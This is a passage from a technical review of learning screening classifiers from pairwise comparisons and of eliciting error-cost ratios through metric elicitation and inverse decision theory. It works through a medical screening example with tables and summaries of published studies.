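Those experiments also used no human comparisons. Feng and colleagues took datasets with known labels and corrupted the labels at the rates their assumption implies. That assumption makes the order random when two patients have the same diagnosis. Real comparisons would not follow it, because a radiologist who doesn't know the diagnoses would still put the more suspicious patient first.

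This can flag far too many patients. Suppose an annotator orders every random pair correctly by case probability. A patient's chance of coming first is then the share F of patients ranked below that patient. With these pairs, equal error costs and no restriction on the classifier, the formula's minimiser flags a patient when (1 + π)F > (2 − π)(1 − F), or F > (2 − π)/3. With π = 0.1, it flags the top 37% of patients, regardless of how ill they are. The correct threshold for equal costs is a probability of 0.5, which at most 20% of patients can reach when the average probability is 0.1. A programme that trains on real comparisons in this way should therefore check the result against some diagnoses, however good the comparisons are.

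### Adding the size of the difference

A radiologist might also say how much more likely one patient is to be ill than another. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Binary Classification with Confidence Difference*, train classifiers on such answers. For two patients x and x′ drawn at random, the confidence difference is c = η(x′) − η(x). The method uses every pair, and the labeller doesn't need to know the diagnoses.

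Averaged over random partners x′, the difference is π − η(x), because the average patient has probability π. So η(x) equals π minus the average of c. If 10% of patients are ill, and a patient is on average 15 percentage points more likely to be ill than the people she is compared with, her case probability is 0.25. This puts her above a threshold of 0.2, which we could not have established from the ordering of patients alone.

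The training method uses this fact one pair at a time. It counts the first patient as ill with weight π − c and healthy with weight 1 − π + c, and the second as ill with weight π + c and healthy with weight 1 − π − c. A single weight can be negative, but the weights average to the right probabilities. Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting risk estimate is unbiased and that its error shrinks at the same 1/√n rate as with Pcomp data. Negative weights can again cause overfitting, so Wang and colleagues use the same kind of correction.

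The method still needs π and also accurate differences. Suppose π is 0.1 and the radiologist doubles every difference. A patient at 0.16 then appears to be at 0.22 and is flagged by mistake. Wang and colleagues prove a bound on the excess risk that allows for errors in both π and the differences. If no loss exceeds 1, the bound rises by four times the error in π plus four times the average error in the differences, and the sampling terms double. An error of 0.05 in π therefore raises the bound by 0.2.

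Wang and colleagues argue that doctors would find it easier to estimate the difference in risk between two patients than the risk of one. That is plausible when the patients are similar, but a doctor who estimates a difference of 15 percentage points is using the same probability scale as one who estimates a risk of 25%. Their experiments used benchmark datasets and data from a recommender system, so the claim about doctors remains a conjecture.

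### Choosing comparisons and labels

In active learning, the learner picks each question after seeing the earlier answers. Suppose the programme has 1,000 undiagnosed patients, a biopsy always gives the correct diagnosis, and the radiologist can say which of two patients is more likely to be ill. Assume for now that her answers are perfect and that every ill patient ranks above every healthy one.

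The obvious plan is to sort everyone and then look for the boundary between healthy and ill. There are 1,000! possible orders, and each answer at best halves the number that remain, so sorting takes about 8,530 comparisons. A biopsy of the patient in the middle of the sorted list then shows which half contains the boundary. Repeatedly halving the list this way finds the boundary with about 10 biopsies, compared with 1,000 if the programme made no comparisons.

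Most of the sorting is unnecessary, because the order among patients far from the boundary doesn't matter. The programme can instead find the median patient and biopsy her. If she is ill, the 500 above her are ill too, and if she is healthy, the 500 below her are healthy. The programme then repeats the step with the remaining half. A standard method called quickselect finds the median of 1,000 patients with about 3,300 comparisons on average. Each later round has half as many patients, so the total is about 6,500.

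It isn't even necessary to find the median. The programme can pick a patient at random, biopsy her, compare everyone else with her and drop the side that her diagnosis settles. When the boundary is in the middle of the list, the averages are as follows:

| Method | Comparisons | Biopsies |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy everyone | 0 | 1,000 |
| Sort everyone, then search | 8,530 | 10 |
| Find and biopsy the median, discard half, repeat | 6,500 | 10 |
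| Biopsy a random patient, discard one side, repeat | 3,350 | 14 |

Choosing patients at random takes about 3,150 fewer comparisons than the median method but about four more biopsies. It is cheaper unless a biopsy costs as much as about 800 comparisons.

### Using the features as well

These methods ignore the patients' features, although a rule based on features could classify many patients whom nobody has biopsied or compared. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017), in *Active classification with comparison queries*, ask how many biopsies and comparisons are needed to learn such a rule. They assume that a score f(x), computed from a patient's features x, is positive for ill patients and negative for healthy ones, and that comparisons reveal which of two patients has the higher score.

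Their example has two features, such as age and a blood value, and a straight line that separates ill from healthy patients. In each round, the learner labels 30 random patients. It then needs at most 30 comparisons to find the ill patient q closest to the line and the closest healthy patient. The learner draws the smallest convex polygon around the ill patients in the sample, which has q as a corner, and extends the two edges that meet at q to form a cone. Each edge leads from q to another ill patient, whose score is at least as high as q's. Since the score is linear, no patient in the cone can score lower than q, so all of them must be ill. The learner constructs a second cone for the healthy patients in the same way.

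In each round, the two cones determine the labels of at least half of the remaining patients with probability at least one half. The number of rounds therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of patients n, and is at most about 2 log₂ n on average. At 60 questions a round, this bound is about 1,200 questions for 1,000 patients, which is worse than biopsying all of them, but only about 2,400 for a million. Using labels alone gives no such saving in the worst case, even with only two features.

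Kane and colleagues trace the saving to a quantity they call the inference dimension. It is the smallest number k such that, for any k cases and any rule in the class, the label of at least one case can be inferred from the labels of the others and comparisons among them. For a cut-off on one measurement, the inference dimension is 3. If three patients all have the same diagnosis, the outer two determine the label of the middle one. If they don't, the middle patient shares a diagnosis with one neighbour, and the other two patients determine that neighbour's label. For a straight line in two dimensions, the inference dimension is at most 7, because at least four of any seven patients share a diagnosis, and the labels and comparisons for some three of those four always determine the label of the fourth.

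If the inference dimension is k, a learner can find the labels of all n cases with on the order of k log k log n questions. Some sets of k cases require a number of questions proportional to k. To reach an error rate of ε, a learner needs a number of questions that grows like log(1/ε) if the inference dimension is finite and like 1/ε if it is infinite.

For a screening rule with three or more features, the number of questions can grow in proportion to the number of patients, n, instead of its logarithm. Kane and colleagues construct sets of n points in three dimensions for which this is true of any learner. They show that logarithmic growth returns under either of two extra conditions. The first is that no patient is too close to the boundary relative to the spread of the data. For d features, the number of questions is then roughly d × log(spread/gap) × log n, where the gap is the distance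 from the boundary to the nearest patient, so even a tiny gap adds relatively few questions. The second is that each patient's features take only a few bits to write down. For a linear rule over N yes-or-no findings, about N² questions, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to determine the decisions for all 2^N possible patients, although nobody had found a fast way to compute those decisions. With 20 findings, N² is 400, and there are about a million possible patients.

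### When the answers are noisy

One wrong answer can ruin these methods, because they never recheck a patient's label once it is settled. *Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) makes the search more robust. Its algorithm sorts the patients with the noisy comparisons, cuts the list into groups and then searches over groups instead of patients. At each step it labels a random sample from the middle group and takes a majority vote. The learner can then train a classifier on the labels inferred for the whole list.

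The number of labels needed depends on how noisy the labels are near the boundary, which Xu and colleagues describe by a parameter κ. When κ = 1 (Massart noise), the probability that a label agrees with the best rule is always above one half by at least a fixed amount. The number of labels then grows only logarithmically in 1/ε, where ε is the target error. A larger κ allows more patients whose labels are close to coin tosses, and the number of labels grows like (1/ε)^(2κ−2). When κ = 2, halving the target error takes about four times as many labels. The number of labels does not depend on the number of features, because the comparisons reduce the problem to finding one cut-off.

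Comparisons cannot reduce the number of labels any further. Xu and colleagues prove that even with unlimited comparisons, a learner needs at least as many labels as it would take to place a cut-off on a perfectly ordered list, again because comparisons do not reveal a shift common to all scores.

Guaranteeing a low error rate requires the radiologist to make very few mistakes when comparing patients on opposite sides of the boundary. Let ν be the share of random pairs in which the two patients belong on opposite sides and she ranks them in the wrong order. Even the best cut-off on her ranking can then misclassify up to √ν of the patients. If ν is 1%, up to 10% of patients could be on the wrong side, and guaranteeing an error of 1% requires ν to be about 1 in 10,000. These are worst-case figures, and mistakes about pairs on the same side of the boundary don't count toward ν.

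Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2020) extended the method of inferring labels from features to noisy answers in *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries*. They assume that asking the same question twice gives the same answer, as it might with a single expert, so repetition can't remove the noise. Instead, the learner sorts a small sample with a method designed for noisy comparisons, uses the agreement among many answers to correct individual ones, and draws inferences only from the cleaned sample. It may leave a small share of patients unlabeled, but with high probability it agrees with the best possible classifier on all the others. Those labels can still be wrong, because even the best classifier makes mistakes when the features do not determine the diagnosis.

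The simplest version of this result assumes Massart noise for comparisons as well, meaning that even a comparison between nearly identical patients is right noticeably more than half the time. The Bradley–Terry model violates this assumption because, for a small utility difference Δ, the probability of a correct answer is about ½ + Δ/4, which approaches ½ as Δ shrinks. Hopkins and colleagues also treat this kind of noise, under a version of the Tsybakov low noise condition, but they need further conditions on the data, such as a gap around the boundary.

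In *Active Classification with Uncertainty Comparison Queries* (Cui and Sato, 2020), the learner replaces labels with two kinds of comparison. It asks which of two patients is more likely to be ill, and which of two patients has the more uncertain diagnosis. The uncertainty comparisons identify a few patients whose probability of illness is close to 0.5. The learner then compares every other patient with these few and classifies each by majority vote. If up to 40% of comparisons are wrong, 35 such patients are enough. The learner doesn't need to sort the patients, and the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of patients.

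### Finding where the probability crosses 0.2

The noisy methods all look for the boundary at which a patient is as likely to be ill as healthy. The screening programme's threshold is 0.2, so the methods do not work unchanged. Cui and Sato's question, which finds patients near 0.5, would have to be changed to which patient is the closer call given the harms, and the expert would need to have the right cost ratio in mind.

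The majority vote of Xu and colleagues fails for a similar reason. Most patients in a group with probabilities near 0.15 are healthy, and the same is true near 0.25. The vote is therefore the same on both sides of the 0.2 threshold, and the search continues up the list until it reaches 0.5, so the programme would send home everyone between 0.2 and 0.5.

The remedy is to use the frequency of illness in each group instead of the majority. Suppose the programme ranks its 1,000 patients, divides the list into ten groups of 100 and biopsies 20 random patients from each group. Isotonic regression then finds the least-squares fit to the results among probabilities that never fall as one moves up the ranking. Whenever a group has a lower frequency than the one below it, the method can merge the two and give both their average, repeating this until no such reversals remain.

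| Group, from least to most suspicious | Ill out of 20 | Raw frequency | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.075 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| 7 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.175 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.175 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Using the raw frequencies, the programme would flag group 7 and send group 8 home, although the radiologist considers group 8 more suspicious. After pooling, both groups have a frequency of 0.175, and the programme flags the top 200 patients.

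That estimate comes from only 40 biopsies and has a standard error of about 0.06, so groups 7 and 8 could easily belong above the threshold. Further biopsies should go to these two groups, since groups 1 to 6 and 9 to 10 look much clearer. When the probability is around 0.2, a standard error of 0.02 requires about 400 biopsies, whereas 10 were enough to locate the boundary exactly in the noise-free example.

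Mistakes close to the threshold do little harm. Under the programme's loss function, the wrong decision for a patient adds |5η − 1| to the expected loss, which is a tenth of a false alarm at a probability of 0.22 and half of one at 0.3. The programme can stop buying biopsies when few patients remain uncertain, or when the two decisions are nearly equally good for those who do.

The same procedure can calibrate the scores of a classifier trained on ordered pairs. The ranking can contain mistakes. They make a patient's position less informative, but the frequencies still estimate how often patients at that position are ill. The biopsied patients have to be a random sample of their group. If doctors biopsy only the patients who worry them, the frequencies will be too high and the programme will flag too many people.

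### Dividing a budget between labels and comparisons

In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) study how to divide a fixed budget between true labels and cheaper preferences. A person judges which of two AI models' answers to the same case is closer to the truth, rather than comparing two patients. The study also has a different aim, which is to estimate a feature of the whole population, such as a regression coefficient, with as little variance as possible.

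In their model a preference costs 1 and a label costs ρ, which is more than 1. A label also reveals the preference, because anyone who knows the truth can see which answer is closer. Dong and colleagues measure how much of each case's influence on the estimate one can determine from the features and the two AI answers (e₃), from these plus the preference (e₂), and from the true label (e₁). The best plan includes preferences whenever

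ρ > (e₁ − e₃) / (e₂ − e₃).

The numerator is the information that a label adds, and the denominator is the information that a preference adds. If the three quantities are 10, 4 and 2, a label adds four times as much as a preference, so buying some preferences is worthwhile when a label costs more than four times as much as a preference. They also prove that preferences alone are not enough if a label contains any information that the preference does not, because the variance of the estimate grows without limit as the share of labelled cases approaches zero.

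Dong and colleagues tested the method on 5,512 online requests that people had scored for politeness, with GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model supplying the two AI answers. In 100 repetitions, mixing labels and preferences gave shorter confidence intervals than spending the whole budget on labels, and the intervals still contained the reference value about 90% of the time, as intended. But they calculated the preferences from the human scores, so every preference was correct, and real annotators might have been less accurate.

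The result does not apply directly to a yes-or-no diagnosis. Suppose one model gives a patient a 0.3 probability of being ill and another gives 0.6. The second prediction is closer to the truth only if she is ill, so a preference that is always correct reveals the diagnosis, and there would be no reason to pay more for a label. In practice, a radiologist who glances at two predictions can prefer the wrong one, but the formula assumes that preferences contain no errors. A programme could still compare what each answer adds with what it costs, but it would first have to measure the radiologist's error rate on patients with known diagnoses.

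## Finding error costs by comparing classifiers

The threshold of 0.2 has so far been an assumption, because neither rankings of patients nor biopsies show how many times worse a missed case is than a false alarm. The head of the screening programme can supply this cost ratio by choosing between classifiers. Suppose that, on the same 10,000 people, classifier A misses 10 ill patients and raises 200 false alarms, while classifier B misses 30 and raises 100. If she prefers B, she considers 20 extra misses less harmful than 100 extra false alarms, so her cost ratio is below 5. If she switches to A when its false alarms fall to 160, she considers 60 extra false alarms less harmful than 20 extra misses, so the ratio is above 3. The threshold equals 1 / (1 + ratio), so it lies between 1/6 and 1/4.

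Each bound is the fraction of the extra people flagged by A who are ill. The first version of A flags 120 more people than B does, 20 of them ill, so the bound is 20/120, or 1/6. The second version flags 80 more, again with 20 ill, so the bound is 20/80, or 1/4. Choosing between the classifiers means deciding whether the extra people are ill often enough to be worth flagging.

The programme could continue with made-up tables and halve the remaining range with each answer. In metric elicitation, Hiranandani and colleagues instead restrict the questions to error tables that some classifier can achieve. The expert can judge either the tables or the classifiers. In an A/B test, for example, different groups of users try different classifiers, and their reactions serve as the answer.

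### Which error tables are possible

The population fixes the numbers of ill and healthy people, so a classifier's true positives and true negatives determine its whole error table. Each classifier can therefore be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its shares of true positives and true negatives. These points fill a region with one corner at flagging everyone and another at flagging nobody. The region is convex because tossing a coin to choose between two classifiers gives a table on the straight line between theirs. Rotating the region by half a turn leaves it unchanged, because reversing all of a classifier's answers turns its true positives into misses and its true negatives into false alarms.

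The best tables lie on the upper edge of this region, and all come from classifiers that flag everyone above some probability. If a classifier flags 400 people, including one with a probability of 0.1 but not another with a probability of 0.3, swapping the two adds 0.2 true positives and removes 0.2 false alarms on average. Swaps like this can improve any classifier that flags 400 people, except the one that flags the 400 with the highest probabilities. The tables on the lower edge come from the opposite rules, which flag everyone below some probability.

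The table shows an invented population of 10,000 people, 300 of whom are ill. Thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3 produce classifiers A and B, respectively. Costs are measured in false alarms, with a cost ratio of 4. The last column gives the share of people who are ill among those who fall between one threshold and the next.

| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Total cost | Ill, up to next threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
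| 0 | 0 | 9,700 | 9,700 | 0.04% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 274 | 290 | 7.5% |
| 0.10 (A) | 10 | 200 | 240 | 14.4% |
| 0.20 | 23 | 123 | 215 | 23.3% |
| 0.30 (B) | 30 | 100 | 220 | 40.0% |
| 0.50 | 60 | 55 | 295 | 66.7% |
| 0.80 | 140 | 15 | 575 | 91.4% |
| 1 | 300 | 0 | 1,200 | |

The total cost falls until the threshold reaches 0.2 and rises afterwards. Raising the threshold sends home the people whose risk of illness lies between the old value and the new one, which lowers the cost as long as fewer than 20% of them are ill. That share keeps growing as the threshold rises, so once a step increases the cost, every later step does too. A different cost ratio moves the turning point but doesn't create a second one. A linear metric, which adds up errors with fixed weights, therefore has a single peak along the upper edge.

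No threshold in this population gives 10 misses with only 160 false alarms, so the second version of A is not achievable. Asking people to choose between thresholds 0.2 and 0.3, which are both achievable, has nearly the same effect. The 0.2 threshold gives 7 fewer misses and 23 more false alarms, so preferring it implies that a miss is more than 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

Hiranandani and colleagues also assume that case probabilities vary continuously, with few people sharing any one value. Each cost ratio then has its own best threshold, so finding the threshold also gives the ratio. A model built on a few yes-or-no findings breaks this assumption. If the eight classifiers in the table were the only ones available, 0.2 would be the best threshold for every cost ratio between 3.3 and 5.9, and choices among them could not narrow that range.

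### The search

Because the metric has one peak, a few comparisons show which part of the range can't contain it. Hiranandani and colleagues search over an angle θ that gives true positives the weight cos θ and true negatives the weight sin θ. A cost ratio of 4 corresponds to 0.245 radians. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, search over thresholds directly, which is easier to follow:

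1. Start with the interval from 0 to 1 and choose a tolerance ε.
2. Divide the interval into four equal parts, which gives five thresholds, a < c < d < e < b.
3. Compute the error table at each threshold from labelled cases.
4. Ask the expert to compare each threshold's table with the next one's, which takes four questions.
5. Keep the part of the interval around the favourite. This is a to d if she likes a or c best, c to e if she likes d best, and d to b if she likes e or b best.
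6. Repeat until the interval is no longer than ε, and return its midpoint.

Here is the search for the head of the programme, with ε = 0.05 and a smoothly varying version of the population above:

| Round | Thresholds compared | Favourite | Interval kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.25 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0, 0.125, 0.25, 0.375, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 to 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.125, 0.188, 0.25, 0.313, 0.375 | 0.188 | 0.125 to 0.25 |
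| 4 | 0.125, 0.156, 0.188, 0.219, 0.25 | 0.188 | 0.156 to 0.219 |
| 5 | 0.156, 0.172, 0.188, 0.203, 0.219 | 0.203 | 0.188 to 0.219 |

After 20 questions, the search returns a threshold of 0.203, which corresponds to a cost ratio of 3.9. The last interval covers ratios from 3.6 to 4.3.

Each round halves the interval, so the number of questions grows with log(1/ε). Reducing the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.01 takes only two more rounds. No method based on such comparisons can do fundamentally better, because the peak has about 1/ε distinguishable positions and each yes-or-no answer can at best rule out half of them.

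The constant factor could be smaller. With a linear metric, a single comparison bounds the ratio by a known number, as with A and B, so five well-chosen made-up tables could narrow the threshold as far as these 20 questions did. But asking four questions per round works for any metric with a single peak, even when nobody knows its formula. It can also reveal answers that contradict a single peak, as when the expert prefers both neighbours to the threshold between them. The algorithm of Hiranandani and colleagues then treats the metric as still rising at that point and continues.

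### Wrong answers

The late questions are hard because the classifiers being compared differ so little. In the fourth round, thresholds of 0.188 and 0.219 treat only about 15 of the 10,000 people differently, and their total costs differ by less than the cost of one false alarm, so nobody could reliably say which is better.

Hiranandani and colleagues allow for this with a simple noise model. The expert may give any answer when the two classifiers' scores differ by less than some amount ε_Ω, but she is always right when they differ by more. They also assume that the people close to the best threshold are neither too sparse nor too dense. Specifically, the share of people within a distance ν of it, on either side, must lie between k₀ν and k₁ν. If the two true weights are scaled so that their squares sum to 1, each elicited weight is then off by at most

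√2 × ε + (2/k₀) × √(2k₁ε_Ω).

Asking more questions shrinks the first term but not the second. The square root appears because the cost curve is flat near its lowest point. Moving the threshold a distance d from the best value raises the cost roughly in proportion to d², so a small uncertainty about costs becomes a much larger uncertainty about thresholds.

Suppose the head can't distinguish total costs that differ by less than the equivalent of 10 false alarms per 10,000 people. The total costs at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.3 differ by only 5, so the search could end at 0.3, which implies a cost ratio of 2.3 instead of 4. The mistake would do little harm in this programme, but it would matter more if someone used the ratio in a clinic where many more patients have probabilities between 0.2 and 0.3.

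The formula doesn't guarantee a small error here. With k₀ = 0.03 and k₁ = 0.09, roughly the densities just above and just below 0.2 in the example, the second term is 0.44, while the true weight on false alarms is 0.24. Even these constants are favorable, since the thousands of people with almost no risk would make k₁ larger. The theorem shows that the error vanishes as the expert becomes more discerning, but it doesn't guarantee a useful answer from a real expert.

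A lapse of attention on an easy question falls outside the noise model and can permanently skew the result. If the head mistakenly prefers 0.5 to 0.25 in the first round, the algorithm keeps the interval from 0.25 to 0.75. Even if all her later answers are right, it ends at about 0.27 and reports a ratio of 2.8.

Asking each question several times and taking the majority answer would help. *Multiclass Performance Metric Elicitation*, by Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, suggests this for experts who are only probably correct. If each answer independently had a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of getting all 20 right would be about 12%. Asking each question five times, for 100 questions in total, would raise it to about 84%. But someone who sees the same two tables again may repeat their first answer, so the repetitions would need different experts or different tables with the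 same trade-off.

### Errors in the tables

The search also requires estimates of the case probabilities, and Hiranandani and colleagues assume that these estimates converge to the true values everywhere as data accumulate. They show that the resulting error in a classifier's table is at most proportional to the largest error in the estimated probabilities.

A badly calibrated model can mislead the search even when the expert never errs. Suppose the model gives a score of 0.35 to people whose true probability is 0.2. The head would correctly choose 0.35 as the cut-off for this model, but the algorithm would infer a cost ratio of 1.9. The wrong ratio would cause no problems until someone retrained the model or used the ratio elsewhere. Calculating the bounds from the counts on the screen, as in the comparison of A and B, avoids this because it doesn't use the model's probabilities.

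It also makes sampling error matter less. If the head is judging the numbers she sees, her answer bounds her cost ratio even if those numbers poorly estimate how the classifiers will perform. If she is judging the classifiers from experience, the counts need to be accurate. If A and B had differed by 20 misses and 100 false alarms in a single sample of 10,000 people, the bound of 5 on the ratio would have a standard error of about 1.2.

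Hiranandani and colleagues tested the search with simulated experts who never made mistakes, so any failure was due to the data and the fitted model. They tried to recover 28 invented metrics on two datasets, one of 19,020 telescope cases and one of 569 breast tumours. The table shows how often the search missed the true angle by more than the tolerance. It also shows which cost ratios lie within each tolerance of a true ratio of 4.

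| Tolerance (radians) | Ratios within tolerance of 4 | Failures, 19,020 cases | Failures, 569 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3.7 to 4.4 | 57% | 79% |
| 0.05 | 3.3 to 5.1 | 14% | 43% |
| 0.08 | 3.0 to 6.0 | 7% | 21% |
| 0.11 | 2.7 to 7.4 | 0% | 7% |

With another setting of the underlying model, the failure rates at a tolerance of 0.05 were 36% and 64%. Hiranandani and colleagues explain that a finite dataset offers a limited number of error tables, so the search can get stuck at the closest one. Asking more questions in a small clinic would therefore not make up for a shortage of labelled cases.

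### Ratio metrics

Some people judge a classifier by a ratio such as the F1 score, which is twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of the number of people flagged and the number of people ill. F1 also has a single peak along the upper edge, so the same search finds the maximum. Flagging one more person, who has probability p of being ill, adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if p is above half its current value. In the example population, the best F1 is about 0.81, so the best threshold is about 0.4 and one miss counts as much as 1.5 false alarms. With a poorer model whose best F1 was 0.4, the threshold would be 0.2 and one miss would count as much as four false alarms.

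The peak therefore shows the expert's trade-off at that point, but not her whole formula. To find the rest, Hiranandani and colleagues run a second search for the classifier she likes least, which lies on the lower edge. Each search gives a set of equations with one unknown left. A computer then tries values for this unknown until both sets describe the same metric, and the expert answers no further questions. A ratio metric takes about twice as many questions as a linear one.

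If the expert's metric is known to be an Fβ score, a generalisation of F1 in which β sets the importance of misses, the first search is enough. The argument about one more flagged person then gives

β² = (true positives / t − people flagged) / people ill,

where t is the threshold at the peak. In the example, a peak at 0.2 has 277 true positives among 400 people flagged, so β is about 1.8.

The full procedure worked less well on real data than the simulations suggest. For one metric, the true weights on true positives and true negatives in the numerator were 0.8 and 0.2, but the search on the telescope data returned 0.23 and 0.77. The elicited metric was still nearly proportional to the true one along the upper edge, so it would rank good classifiers in much the same way. But a hospital that read the weights as someone's priorities would get those priorities backwards. In the second search,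 a clinician must also make an odd comparison, judging which of two programmes that flag the least likely patients is worse.

### Several classes and fairness

When a system has more than two possible answers, there are more weights to find. Suppose the programme distinguishes healthy people, benign growths and cancers. If only the share of correct answers in each class matters, Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues compare the first class with each of the others, using classifiers that predict only those two. This takes one binary search for each class after the first. With a tolerance of 0.01, three classes took 56 questions and four took 84.

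If every kind of mistake has its own weight, there are 6 unknown weights for three classes and 12 for four. The edge of the achievable region can then have flat parts, where many error tables are equally good for the same weights. The search therefore stays on a sphere inside the region, where each set of weights has a single best table, and adjusts one angle at a time. In simulations, this took 320 questions for three classes and 704 for four. At 30 seconds per question, the four-class search would take an expert almost six hours. Systems that can defer raise a similar problem, because the expert must also weigh the number of consultations.

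Fairness adds a term that depends on how error rates differ between groups. Suppose a population has as many ill women as ill men. Classifier X misses 10% of each group, while classifier Y misses 12% of the women and 4% of the men, and both raise the same number of false alarms. Y misses fewer ill people overall (8% against 10%), so no set of fixed error costs that treats women and men alike can explain a preference for X. If the head also penalises the squared difference between the two miss rates, with weight w, then preferring X implies w × 0.08² > 0.02. This puts w above 3.1, on a scale where missing every ill patient has a cost of 1.

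*Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) shows how to find quadratic metrics. A quadratic function is almost linear over a small enough area, so the method runs the linear search in several small areas, estimates the trade-off in each and combines the results into the full formula. An earlier method, described in *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (Hiranandani, 2021), handles absolute instead of squared differences between groups. Both methods can also find how much accuracy the expert would give up for fairness.

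| Metric | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Two classes, fixed error costs | proportional to log(1/ε); 20 at ε = 0.05 |
| Ratio metric such as F1 | about twice as many; no increase for an Fβ score with unknown β |
| k classes, weights on correct answers only | k − 1 searches; 84 for four classes at ε = 0.01 |
| k classes, a cost for every kind of mistake | 704 for four classes at ε = 0.01 |
| Quadratic and fairness terms | roughly proportional to the number of unknown weights |

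Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues prove that the number of questions their method needs for quadratic metrics is close to the smallest possible. That number may not be the main obstacle, though, because searching within a small area means comparing classifiers that hardly differ, and people find these comparisons hardest. The researchers tested their method with simulated experts rather than people.

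### A trial with ten people

Ali and colleagues tested the basic method on people, in what they describe as its first implementation. They trained a model on half of a set of 699 breast tumours and used the other half to compute error tables for different thresholds. Participants saw two tables side by side, each as a flow chart and a bar chart with counts per 100 patients, and clicked on the one they preferred. After some practice questions, the interface ran the search with a tolerance of 0.05. Participants then compared 15 random pairs of tables without being told that the search had ended. The researchers checked how often the elicited metric predicted each participant's choices on these pairs.

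| Elicited threshold | Implied cost ratio | Participants | Correct predictions out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 31 | 2 | 13, 15 |
| 0.125 | 7 | 3 | 13, 14, 14 |
| 0.141 | 6 | 3 | 13, 15, 15 |
| 0.328 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| 0.359 | 1.8 | 1 | 13 |

The metric correctly predicted more than 85% of the answers for nine of the ten participants and 73% for the tenth. Overall, 136 of 150 predictions were correct, which is encouraging because the participants made real choices and the search did not use the test pairs.

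Still, the result is weaker evidence than it looks. A score of 13 out of 15 is compatible with a long-run success rate between about 60% and 98%. Ali and colleagues also note that they had no baseline. Almost any sensible cost ratio gives the right answer when one classifier makes fewer errors of both kinds, or makes many fewer misses and only one or two more false alarms. Six of the ten participants had ratios of 6 or 7, so using one ratio for all six might have predicted their answers just as well.

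The elicited ratios are also less precise than they appear. A threshold of 0.031 implies a ratio of 31, but the last interval of the search ran from 0.016 to 0.047, so the ratio could be anywhere from 20 to 63. Because the test half had only about 350 people, some late questions may have shown tables that were identical or differed by a single patient.

The participants were aged 25 to 28 and had all studied at graduate level, but none were doctors and only two reported any knowledge of healthcare. The study therefore shows that educated laypeople can use the interface and answer fairly consistently, but not that oncologists would, or that the ratios elicited from them would lead to better decisions for patients.

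The interviews afterwards partly support the case for comparisons. All ten participants could say which kind of mistake was worse, but none could say with full confidence how many times worse. They agreed that comparing tables was easier than naming a number. They also wanted to see rates as well as counts, and a description of what each mistake would mean for a patient. After a few rounds, they tended to ignore the bar charts. Ali and colleagues recommend that future studies ask for a direct guess to compare with the elicited ratio.

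Even if each participant's ratio were accurate, a programme would still have to combine them. Averaging the ten thresholds gives 0.155, which corresponds to a ratio of about 5.5. Averaging the ten ratios gives about 10.5, mostly because two participants have ratios of 31. Koyejo's course slides, *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, list eliciting a metric from a group of stakeholders as a separate line of research.

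A hospital could test whether the method works for its own staff more rigorously than with 15 random pairs. Suppose a radiologist guesses that a missed case is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, but the search returns a ratio of 4. The hospital could ask her to choose between a classifier with 10 misses and 240 false alarms and one with 30 misses and 100 false alarms. The two are equally good at a ratio of 7, so she would choose the first if her guess is right and the second if the elicited ratio is right. A handful of such pairs would show which ratio describes her better.

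## Inferring error costs from the expert's own decisions

A doctor trades misses against false alarms whenever she decides about a patient, even if she has never seen an error table. Each decision compares flagging the patient with sending the patient home, so the threshold formula gives a bound on her cost ratio C_FN / C_FP. If she flags a patient with case probability η, the ratio is at least (1 − η) / η, and if she doesn't, it is at most that.

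Suppose she treats a patient at 0.25 but not one at 0.15. The first decision implies that her ratio is at least 0.75/0.25 = 3, and the second implies that it is at most 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. These bounds hold only if she uses the same probabilities as the person doing the calculation and always picks the action with the lower expected cost.

Inverse decision theory extends this calculation to many decisions. Davies (2005) and Swartz and co-authors (2006) introduced it for doctors who decide on treatment after a few yes-or-no tests. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows when the method identifies the costs and how many decisions it needs.

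### Why close calls carry the information

In their setting, an observer knows how features and diagnoses are distributed and can therefore compute η for every patient. She watches an expert decide on m patients drawn at random, and wants to find the expert's threshold t. The table shows what single decisions reveal if t is 0.2:

| Case probability | Decision | What it implies about the cost ratio |
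|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | nothing |
| 0.02 | no | at most 49 |
| 0.15 | no | at most 5.7 |
| 0.25 | yes | at least 3 |
| 0.90 | yes | at least 0.11 |
| 1 | yes | nothing |

When the correct decision is certain, an expert's choice reveals nothing about error costs, because every expert would choose the same way. Laidlaw and Russell give the example of a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test for a dangerous disease. Nobody would quarantine this traveller, but people might disagree about one who has symptoms and no test result, depending on how they weigh freedom against public health. If every case is certain, no algorithm can infer the costs from any number of decisions.

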